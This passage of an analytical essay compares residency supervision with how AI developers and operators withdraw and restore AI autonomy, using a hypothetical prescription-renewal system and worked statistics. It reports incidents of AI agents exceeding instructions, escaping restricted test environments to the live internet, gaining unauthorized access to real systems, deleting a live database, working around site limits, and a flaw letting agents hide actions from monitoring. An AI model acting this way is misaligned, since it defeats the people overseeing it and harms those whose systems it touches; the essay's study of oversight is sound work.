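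OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, OpenAI gave the 20 September incident as the reason, though both may have played a part.

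OpenAI decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having the system attacked in further tests. It told teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. They did, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in the headline are counted from the incident. If Condon has the timing right, the wider pause began on 25 September and lasted about six days.

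This test was much harder than the July replay, because the agents were looking for weaknesses that OpenAI didn't already know about. But OpenAI set the test, marked it and decided it had passed. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its internal system earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. Neither organization had verified the fixes by late October, more than three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

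Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

### Anthropic's halted tests and training

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in one of the institute's own tests. In all these cases, the models were running without their usual safeguards because the testers wanted to see what the models could do.

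Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing its records, not through routine monitoring. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, while preparing records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search had covered roughly 141,000 records. A later search of 481 million found no others of similar severity.

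Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model trains) that it considered higher-risk.

The conditions for return differed by activity:

- For its own hacking tests, Anthropic moved the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and added a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
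- Outside testers had to commit to a set of practices, such as running tests without internet access by default, checking the configuration before every test, and telling the model exactly what is off limits.
- Training environments needed a similar detector. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for a better version of the detector.

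The hacking tests had resumed by then too, although Anthropic was still working out why the models had behaved as they did. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, it was also blaming the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It later assessed this behavior as more severe than anything it had reported before. Resuming the tests was defensible, because a detector that blocks an action works whatever the cause, but it means the models were allowed to continue mainly because they were monitored more closely. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

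Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation only after the external tests had resumed. The investigation would last at least eight weeks, and METR would have access to staff and records.

In October, about six weeks after announcing that the earlier tests had resumed, Anthropic withdrew some of the autonomy again. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, in tests and in internal use. Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). The case resembles that of the Toronto residents who came back to the board of examiners, although Anthropic's second problem was not quite the same as its first.

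Both companies had a similar gap in their oversight. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, and Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A residency can let a resident make mistakes in a simulated exam because the patient is an actor, but some of these AI evaluations turned out not to be purely simulated.

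Anthropic's most careful process for returning something to use came before these events, in April. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty ones, including some that rewarded cheating, were reaching training faster than staff could check them. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before entering another training run. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The physicians in British Columbia similarly looked for another explanation when a trainee did badly.

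### Waiting before granting autonomy

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in training the company's next model. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) attributes the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and says that no incident caused it. Anthropic also won't use a new frontier model to help build its successors for the first 14 days. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

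Neither measure withdraws a permission a system already had. The 14-day rule is more like requiring first-year residents to start under direct supervision, and it has the advantage that nobody needs to suspect a problem first. But residents leave direct supervision after an assessment, whereas the rule, as announced, runs for a fixed time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection applies to most of the developers' pauses, whereas a residency program at least has to keep a file that an appeal panel can read.

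### Amazon and Replit

Companies that use AI agents have mostly responded to problems by putting a person back into the process. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the cause, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI.

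The dispute matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If AI-written code caused the outages, a senior engineer reading that code may catch the next fault. If the systems allowed any engineer's mistake to spread too far, extra review of AI-assisted changes will miss mistakes made without AI, and senior engineers will have less time to fix the underlying weakness. It is also unclear what would let Amazon drop the requirement. Such a rule can easily become permanent, or lapse when reviewers get busy.

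Replit sells an AI agent that builds software. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was testing it and had told it to make no changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced several new safeguards. The agent would work by default on a development database separate from the live one, and users would get a mode in which it could discuss and plan but not change anything.

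Lemkin had relied on an instruction, and Replit replaced it with a restriction on what the agent could access. Tech Trenches takes a similar view, which its writer reached after one of his own coding agents ignored a rule written in capitals. Replit also didn't need a test for restoring the old access, because the agent can do most of its work on the separate copy. A residency doesn't have this option, because a resident can't become an independent doctor without returning to real admissions.

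### A sepsis alert, driverless cars and prescription renewals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision because the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms as a result (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

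The committee resembles a residency's clinical competency committee, except that it judged a tool instead of a person. Its decision was also easier than most because the alert was only advisory. Staff could still look for sepsis themselves, and the hospital did not have to find anyone to do the model's job. Finlayson and colleagues do not describe any test the model would have had to pass before being switched back on.

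Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. The department judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. State regulations already listed both as grounds for suspension.

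Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel, so the department had moved it back to direct supervision instead of banning it from the road. The department told Cruise which steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement but set no date. Airlines treat a pilot who has failed a check the same way. Cruise resumed supervised driving in several cities in 2024 but never got its California driverless permits back, because General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

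The accusation about safety information illustrates that an AI system's supervisor often relies on what the company reports, as a resident's supervisor relies on what the resident reports. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators, a problem that better driving software would not have solved.

Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medication, and their review is then reduced in stages. If they found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000. The conditions for restoring physician review therefore matter, but coverage of the launch focused on when review would be reduced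 and included little about them.

### The cases beside residency's steps

OpenAI's threshold for Astra and California's permit rules are the only clear examples here of criteria set before a problem occurred. Residency isn't much better, since most programs rely on a director's judgment, but programs know beforehand which steps are available and who has to approve them. The developers, as well as Replit and Amazon, mostly worked out those details after an incident.

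The developers set better conditions for return than many residencies do. They required finished repairs instead of setting a date, and they let different kinds of work resume at different times. But they faced pressure to hurry. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A residency with four people on the night schedule faces similar pressure to trust a resident too early.

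In these cases, the same company repaired the system, tested it and decided that it was ready, which is the biggest departure from good residency practice. Only Cruise had to satisfy anyone else before it could return.

The table leaves out Utah's pilot and Anthropic's November measures, which concern when to grant autonomy. The trigger column also shows whether anyone had set the trigger in advance.

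| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What changed | Required for return | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model, 2026 | Unwanted actions in staff use; improvised | OpenAI | All access paused | New tests, training and monitoring; replay of past failures | Yes, limited and monitored |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Hugging Face attack, improvised; Astra's hacking ability, fixed in 2023 framework | OpenAI | Code execution and internet tools in research, some training, Astra work | Stronger isolation and monitoring, workload by workload | Mostly, by 1 September |
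| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unapproved internet access; improvised | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for top models | Gap closed, further attack tests | Yes, 1 October, without internet access |
| Anthropic, July–August 2026 | Unauthorized access to real systems; improvised | Anthropic | Hacking tests, higher-risk training | Isolation, blocking detector, commitments from testers | Mostly, by 31 August |
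| Anthropic, October 2026 | Claude worked around website limits; improvised | Anthropic | Live web access in internal evaluations | Assurance that it can control its agents | Not reported |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Outages, cause disputed; improvised | Amazon | Senior approval for AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted database; improvised | Replit | Agent kept away from live databases by default | None; a lasting change | Not intended |
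| Michigan sepsis alert, April 2020 | False alarms as patients changed; apparently improvised | Hospital AI committee | Alert switched off | None described | Not reported |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Crash and disputed safety information; grounds fixed in regulations | California regulator | Driverless permits; supervised testing still allowed | Steps set by the regulator, to its satisfaction | No |

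## When and how far to withdraw an AI system's autonomy

Most of the organizations in these cases decided what to withdraw only after something had gone wrong. When a resident struggles, the program has to notice the problem, restrict what the resident does alone and find someone to cover the work. The operator of an AI system, the organization that puts it to use, can plan all of this before it grants any autonomy.

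Suppose 40 clinics use the same AI system to renew prescriptions. The system sends each renewal straight to the pharmacy, and later that day a pharmacist at the clinic spends about a minute checking it and corrects any mistake. This later review resembles oversight in residency. Each clinic has 50 renewals a week, of which its pharmacist normally corrects two (4%). If the clinics withdrew the system's autonomy, a pharmacist would have to open the patient's record and approve each renewal before it went out, which takes about five minutes.

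### After one serious error

A single serious error may show little about a resident, and a program that overreacts can damage the resident's career. An AI system has no career to damage, and its operator can return it to closer supervision without deciding whether it was at fault. A false alarm mainly means some extra work for staff and some delay for patients, so the operator can act on much weaker evidence than a program director should.

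The clinics could agree on a short list of errors that end unsupervised renewals at once, such as renewing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. These errors should count even if a pharmacist catches them before the patient collects the drug, because they are as much evidence about the system as errors that reach the patient. As with residents, vigilant checking can hide how unsafe the work is.

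Under *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams in which people work alongside AI systems, a critical error immediately lowers the system's autonomy by one level, and any team member can order the change without approval. Before moving up, the system must spend at least three review cycles at the first level, five at the second and eight at the third. A director has to decide whether to change a resident's supervision on every ward, but a pharmacist who sees an AI system make a dangerous prescription renewal should be able to lower its autonomy without waiting for a manager.

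An AI system can change overnight, as residents rarely do, because its supplier may replace the underlying model. *Soei* (2026), a proposed design for recording the evidence behind AI agents' software work, grants autonomy for one class of task at a time. It withdraws that autonomy automatically when a measure passes its limit in a rerun of earlier tasks or in live use, for example after a model upgrade. The clinics could go further and return to prior approval after every upgrade until the new version has passed such a rerun.

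### The Digital Apprentice

Many declines are probably too gradual to show up as one serious error. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a preprint from the company Pheo, propose tracking how often people have to correct the system's work. The system holds its autonomy separately for each skill, at one of four levels:

| Level | What the system may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
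| Observe only | Take in examples of people's work and produce nothing | Authorizes the move to the next level |
| Sandbox | Produce drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce work meant for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Do the work alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

For each skill, the operator divides the outputs into windows of *N* in a row. If a person had to correct output *x*, then *c*(*x*) = 1, and otherwise *c*(*x*) = 0. The correction rate of a window *W* is

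ρ(*W*) = (1/|*W*|) × Σ *c*(*x*), summed over every output *x* in *W*

Two corrections in a window of 50 therefore give a rate of 2/50, or 4%.

A skill drops to a lower level of autonomy automatically when its correction rate rises above a set limit, or when incoming requests differ too much from those the system has handled before. To move up, including after a drop, a skill needs a correction rate that is below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also score well. A person must then authorize the promotion on the record. Automatic demotion would be unfair to a resident, who should hear the reasons and have a chance to reply, but an AI system has no such claim.

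The requirement to improve on an earlier window seems mistaken. A system that needed no corrections three windows ago can't do better, so it can't move up. With windows of 50, a system whose correction rate stays at 4% would meet the requirement by luck about 40% of the time.

The correction rate also becomes less informative at the autonomous level, where people look only at exceptions. The formula counts unread outputs as correct because nobody corrects them. The clinics avoid this because pharmacists still check every renewal. An operator that checks only a sample should calculate the rate from that sample alone, and will then be slower to notice a decline. *HAIF* suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20% of the work at its third level. At that rate, the system would have to produce 250 outputs to fill a window of 50 checked outputs.

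Operators also have to decide what counts as a correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against relying on approval rates, because a reviewer may fix a proposal and then approve it. If every pharmacist changed the dose and clicked "approve", the approval rate would be 100%, and the system would repeat the mistake once it worked alone.

There is almost no evidence that the Digital Apprentice's rules work. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look things up in the professional's documents, and 0.957 after it had also received structured material on the professional's methods. The average fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic and returned to 0.957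 after a change of technique. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and no person had checked the answers before they were scored. The pilot did not test demotion, and the paper gives no values for the limits.

The pilot does illustrate why an operator should track several qualities at once. On the new topic the average fell by less than 0.03, but the score for practical advice was only 0.770 and rose to 0.905 after the change. An operator that looked only at the average could easily have missed this weakness in practical advice.

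### Demotion in a cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that already diagnose and repair faults in the network of a major cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agents suggest repairs and people carry them out. At the next level, the agents make repairs themselves but need approval first. Above that, they act without prior approval and their repairs are reviewed afterwards. At the highest level, they act alone on approved kinds of fault.

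Three mechanisms can reduce the agents' authority:

- If the failure rate for one kind of fault passes a threshold within a set time, the agents drop to a lower level for that kind of fault only.
- If failures rise across all kinds of fault, the whole system can return to giving advice.
- If engineers repeatedly override the agents, the pattern triggers a review and possibly a demotion.

The second mechanism can catch a problem spread too thinly across categories to trigger any one of them, much as a competency committee can combine concerns from several wards. The third relies on people who may notice trouble before it appears in the failure rate.

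Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help and make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which has affected customers. But this is an insider's account without raw numbers. Malik gives no thresholds and doesn't report how often a demotion happened or whether the system needed it, so an operator could copy the structure but not the settings.

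### Where to set the limit

The clinics can work out their own limit. If each of a week's 50 renewals has an independent 4% chance of needing correction, a clinic will average two corrections a week, with more in some weeks by chance. If the clinic withdraws autonomy whenever its pharmacist corrects six or more, the chance of a false alarm in a normal week is about 1.4%. Over 20 normal weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.986^20, or about 25%.

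If the correction rate rises to 12%, the rule catches it in the first week about 56% of the time and within two weeks about 81% of the time. Other limits give different results:

| Corrections that trigger withdrawal | False alarm in a normal week | At least one false alarm in 20 normal weeks | Rise to 12% caught in one week | Caught within two weeks | Average extra errors before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
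| 5 or more | 4.9% | 63% | 73% | 93% | 5 |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 25% | 56% | 81% | 7 |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 7% | 39% | 63% | 10 |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 2% | 25% | 43% | 16 |

The last column counts errors beyond the normal two a week. The best row depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a wrong renewal. If the clinic returns to prior approval for two weeks after each alarm, the pharmacist spends four extra minutes on each of 100 renewals, or almost seven hours. A limit of five would cause about 1.8 more false alarms a year than a limit of six, adding roughly 12 hours of work, but the clinic would avoid one or two wrong renewals each time the error rate tripled. That is probably worth the extra work for blood thinners but not for skin cream.

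That suggests a separate limit for each group of drugs, but each group would then have fewer renewals to judge by. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping separate records for each class of action and calculating how many observations the operator needs before widening the system's authority. It also warns against widening authority based on a percentage from a small sample. The clinics can withdraw autonomy on less evidence than they need to grant it, because a mistaken withdrawal does less harm than a mistaken promotion.

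Longer windows make better use of the same data. Suppose a clinic looks at 100 renewals every two weeks and acts on ten or more corrections. Its chance of a false alarm over 20 weeks is about 7%, the same as with a weekly limit of seven, but it catches a rise in corrections to 12% within two weeks 77% of the time instead of 63%. After a sudden collapse, however, the system could keep sending out wrong renewals for two weeks. Weber and Taneja also allow rolling windows, which the operator recalculates after every output. These raise the alarm sooner but make false alarms more likely.

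*HAIF* demotes a system when its error rate exceeds the threshold in two consecutive cycles. If the clinics withdrew autonomy only after two consecutive weeks with six or more corrections each, the chance of a false alarm over 20 weeks would be about 0.4%. But the rule would catch a rise to 12% within two weeks only 32% of the time, so it makes sense only if errors on a list of serious errors also trigger withdrawal.

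All these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. If one morning's laboratory results fail to arrive, ten renewals may go wrong together. A clinic will therefore see more false alarms than the table predicts, and it should check any proposed limit against its own past records.

### One task, one clinic or every copy

Dr. Moran's habit of settling on one diagnosis too early is her own, and restricting her does nothing about other residents. If the AI system ignores a kidney test at one clinic, the copies at the other 39 will probably ignore it too. But the cause could be local, such as test results arriving late at that clinic. The University of Michigan's sepsis alert began to fail because of a change in the patients, without any change to the model.

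One advantage of shared faults is that the clinics can pool their evidence. If a new version raised the correction rate everywhere from 4% to 6%, each pharmacist would go from two corrections a week to three and would be unlikely to notice. The limit of six would catch the change at a given clinic only 8% of the time each week. But across all 40 clinics, weekly corrections would rise from about 80 to about 120, and at the old rate, chance alone would push the total above 100 only about once in 100 weeks. No residency program could detect such a small decline in one resident so quickly.

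With 40 clinics, there is also a 44% chance each week that at least one reaches the limit of six even if nothing is wrong. If one clinic's alarm withdrew autonomy everywhere, the system would spend most of the year under prior approval. It would be better to restrict renewals at that clinic and examine the figures from the others. Three or more clinics would reach the limit in the same week by chance only about 2% of the time, so that would be a reasonable trigger for a wider withdrawal.

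After one serious error, the operator usually doesn't know the cause yet, but it can withdraw a narrow permission at every clinic. Returning all 2,000 weekly renewals to prior approval would take about 133 extra hours a week, the work of more than three full-time pharmacists. If the error involved a blood thinner and these drugs make up 5% of renewals, restricting only them would take about seven extra hours a week. The operator can then restore the permission clinic by clinic as it rules out causes.

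| What the operator finds | Where to withdraw autonomy |
|---|---|
| Cause not yet known | The kind of renewal involved, at every clinic |
| The model ignores kidney tests | Every drug whose dose depends on the kidneys, at every clinic |
| The fault came with a new version | Every task, at clinics running that version |
| One clinic's test results arrive late | Renewals that depend on tests, at that clinic |
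| The system could edit records it was only meant to read | Editing of records, wherever the clinics use the same settings |

The second row covers more than the drug in the original error for the same reason that Dr. Moran's restrictions covered new symptoms on the ward as well as admissions. Other organizations may use the same model, so the operator should tell the supplier about the error. A program director rarely has to warn anyone else while the resident stays in the program.

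### Capability and permission

An operator can withdraw autonomy faster if it doesn't first have to settle what the system is capable of. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose rating every AI system on two five-level scales, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the organization allows it to do. The allowed level can be lower than the capability level but not higher.

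ExxonMobil, where Zheng and colleagues work, uses two such systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, but the company requires a person to watch it and approve important actions, because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers with questions about oil and gas wells. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

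If conditions change, the company can have people do the data repairs themselves without reassessing the system's capabilities. This is a bit like administrative leave for a resident, which a director can order before an investigation is finished. The system's builders also don't have to defend it before the operator restricts it. Ratings of capability and autonomy can even move in opposite directions, as when OpenAI slowed work on Astra partly because the model might have become too good at hacking.

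After a fall in performance, the capability rating may be wrong. If the clinics lower the system's permission but leave the old rating on file, a manager may rely on it to restore the permission a month later. Clinics that withdraw permission because of errors should therefore also mark the capability rating as unconfirmed. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much judgments of the right level vary. If they vary a lot, an operator that wants to keep its savings could look for a lenient reviewer.

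### Slow withdrawal and inattentive reviewers

Supervisors pass weak residents partly because they have no notes and fear an appeal. The operator of an AI system has logs and faces no appeal from the system, but it has other reasons to delay withdrawing autonomy. It may have cut staff because it expected savings, and the manager who has to admit the system is failing may be the one who chose it. Money already spent on the system shouldn't affect the decision, but it often makes people reluctant to give up.

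Automatic demotion helps because nobody has to find the courage to order it. But a manager can still raise the limit after an awkward week, or reclassify corrections as matters of taste. The clinics could guard against this by requiring someone outside the renewal project to approve any change to the limit, and by recording the reason.

Reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Suppose pharmacists catch every error at first but only half after months of mostly correct renewals. The recorded correction rate falls from 4% to 2%, which looks like an improvement and would help the system qualify for promotion under the Digital Apprentice's rules. If the true error rate then rises to 12%, pharmacists will correct only 6% of renewals. A clinic's chance of reaching its limit of six corrections in a given week will be 8%, compared with 56% if pharmacists still caught every error.

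People do seem to review AI systems' work less as the systems do more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organizations and measured the share of proposed code changes that got a formal review from a person other than the author. That share stayed at roughly 80% for changes without traceable AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%.

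Weber and Taneja want operators to monitor how attentive reviewers are, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, planting errors to see whether reviewers find them. They don't describe how to run one. The clinics might add two false renewals with known mistakes to each pharmacist's weekly list, making sure that neither can reach a pharmacy. If a pharmacist catches ten of the 20 planted over ten weeks, the operator can divide that pharmacist's recorded correction rate by 0.5, so a recorded 6% suggests a true error rate of 12%.

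This estimate is rough. With 10 of 20 caught, the pharmacist's real catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, which would put the true error rate between about 8% and 22%. The planted mistakes must also be about as hard to spot as real ones, because easier ones would make reviewers look too good. The pharmacists should know the checks exist, and the clinics should treat a low catch rate first as a sign that someone has too much to review. Using it to discipline people would give pharmacists a reason to hunt for planted errors rather than real ones.

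According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an operator should not widen a system's authority if reviewers approve more work without changes while the operator also has to undo more of it afterwards. For the clinics, that would mean fewer corrections by their own pharmacists but more calls from the pharmacies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets a related standard for systems whose every important action needs a person's approval. A system counts as working at that level only if the approval log shows substantive approvals, and a setting that requires them isn't enough. Otherwise, an operator could believe it had withdrawn autonomy when people were approving the system's actions without properly checking them.

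### Who takes the work back

When a program restricts Dr. Moran, a senior doctor sits in on her admissions or other residents take her night shifts. People also have to step in when an operator restricts an AI system, approving or redoing work that the system may have been producing much faster than they ever did.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling finished code changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labeled about 90% of its code changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

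The company kept up mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without commenting.

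Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality didn't visibly suffer. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had enthusiastic managers and no spending limit on AI tools.

The company would nevertheless find it hard to withdraw autonomy. Requiring a person to review every change would add about 47% more reviews (1 / 0.68) to a load that has already doubled. Requiring written comments on every change would make reviewers comment on almost five times as many changes as they do now. They would probably respond with more silent approvals. More AI review may not relieve them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted AI review didn't report less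 difficulty keeping up. It also mentions StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents state that humans must not review code. A company that follows such a rule for long may have nobody ready to start reviewing again.

The people who take the work back may also be worse at it than they used to be. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 began using an AI tool to spot these growths in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors who did them had each performed more than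 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused when it is off.

Other explanations are possible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that adjustment may not fully remove, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may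 have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

One figure in the study fits these doubts. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the tool, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Randomized trials have found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points on average. Something else may therefore have lowered detection with or without the tool, though doctors who had stopped looking carefully might also do worse when using it.

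A later study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors in the earlier study were still using the tool on other patients when they did worse without it.

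The Norwegian study is closer to what happens when an operator withdraws an AI system completely, but it is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The results are also averaged over many colonoscopies per doctor, so they might not show a bad first few weeks, when staff have to cope with a sudden withdrawal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

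Doctors also still operated the camera themselves with both colonoscopy tools, but a pharmacist who has spent two years on one-minute checks has had much less practice working through a patient's record. The clinics could keep their pharmacists in practice by giving them five of the 50 weekly renewals to do from scratch. This would also show how often the pharmacists make mistakes, which the clinics would need to know before deciding that an error rate of 4% or 6% is too high for the system.

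The clinics should also name the people who will take over and check that they have the time. A clinic that returns to prior approval needs a little over three extra hours a week. A neighboring clinic could lend it a pharmacist, but not if all 40 clinics return to prior approval at once.

*HAIF* also demotes a system as soon as the team no longer has enough people to check its work. This rule is sensible, but approving a renewal in advance takes the pharmacist five times as long as checking it afterwards. A clinic that had just lost half its pharmacists would be giving the rest more work, and they would soon be approving renewals without reading them. The clinic has to cut the number of renewals as well as the system's permission. It could have its pharmacists approve only the drugs that patients can't safely go without for a week, and tell the other patients how long they will have to wait.

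## Repairing, retesting and restoring an AI system, or retiring it

Once pharmacists are approving renewals in advance again, the clinics have time to find out what went wrong. At this point, a residency program looks for the cause of the admissions a resident handled badly, writes a plan, tests whether it worked and decides what to do next. An operator can follow the same steps with an AI system, and can also run experiments on it that a program director could not run on a resident.

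### Finding the fault

At least five kinds of fault can produce the same rise in wrong renewals, and each needs its own repair.

| Fault | What would point to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The new version does worse than the old one on the same requests | Return to the old version, or wait for a corrected one |
| Changed inputs | Every version does worse on recent requests than on earlier ones | Mend the data feed, and send incomplete requests to a pharmacist |
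| Wrong permissions | The logs show actions that nobody meant the system to take | Take the access away |
| Poor instructions | The system follows its instructions and the renewal is still wrong | Rewrite them, then retest all the work they cover |
| Poor reviewer | Two pharmacists disagree about the same renewals, or miss planted errors | Agree on what counts as an error, and give each reviewer less to check |

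Suppose the supplier upgrades the model in March, and in the same week the correction rate at 12 of the 40 clinics rises from 4% to 12%. The manager blames the upgrade and reinstalls February's version, but the rate stays at 12%. It rose because the laboratory that serves those 12 clinics changed the format of its reports that week. The system now receives a blank in place of the kidney result, and both versions treat a blank as normal.

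The other 28 clinics received the same upgrade and did no worse, which should have made the manager suspicious. It is the same check as asking how the other residents on a ward are doing. The clinics can then settle the question by running stored requests from the 12 clinics through both versions, with pharmacists who don't know which version produced which answer:

| | 300 requests from February | 300 requests from March |
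|---|---|---|
| February's version | 12 wrong | 37 wrong |
| March's version | 13 wrong | 35 wrong |

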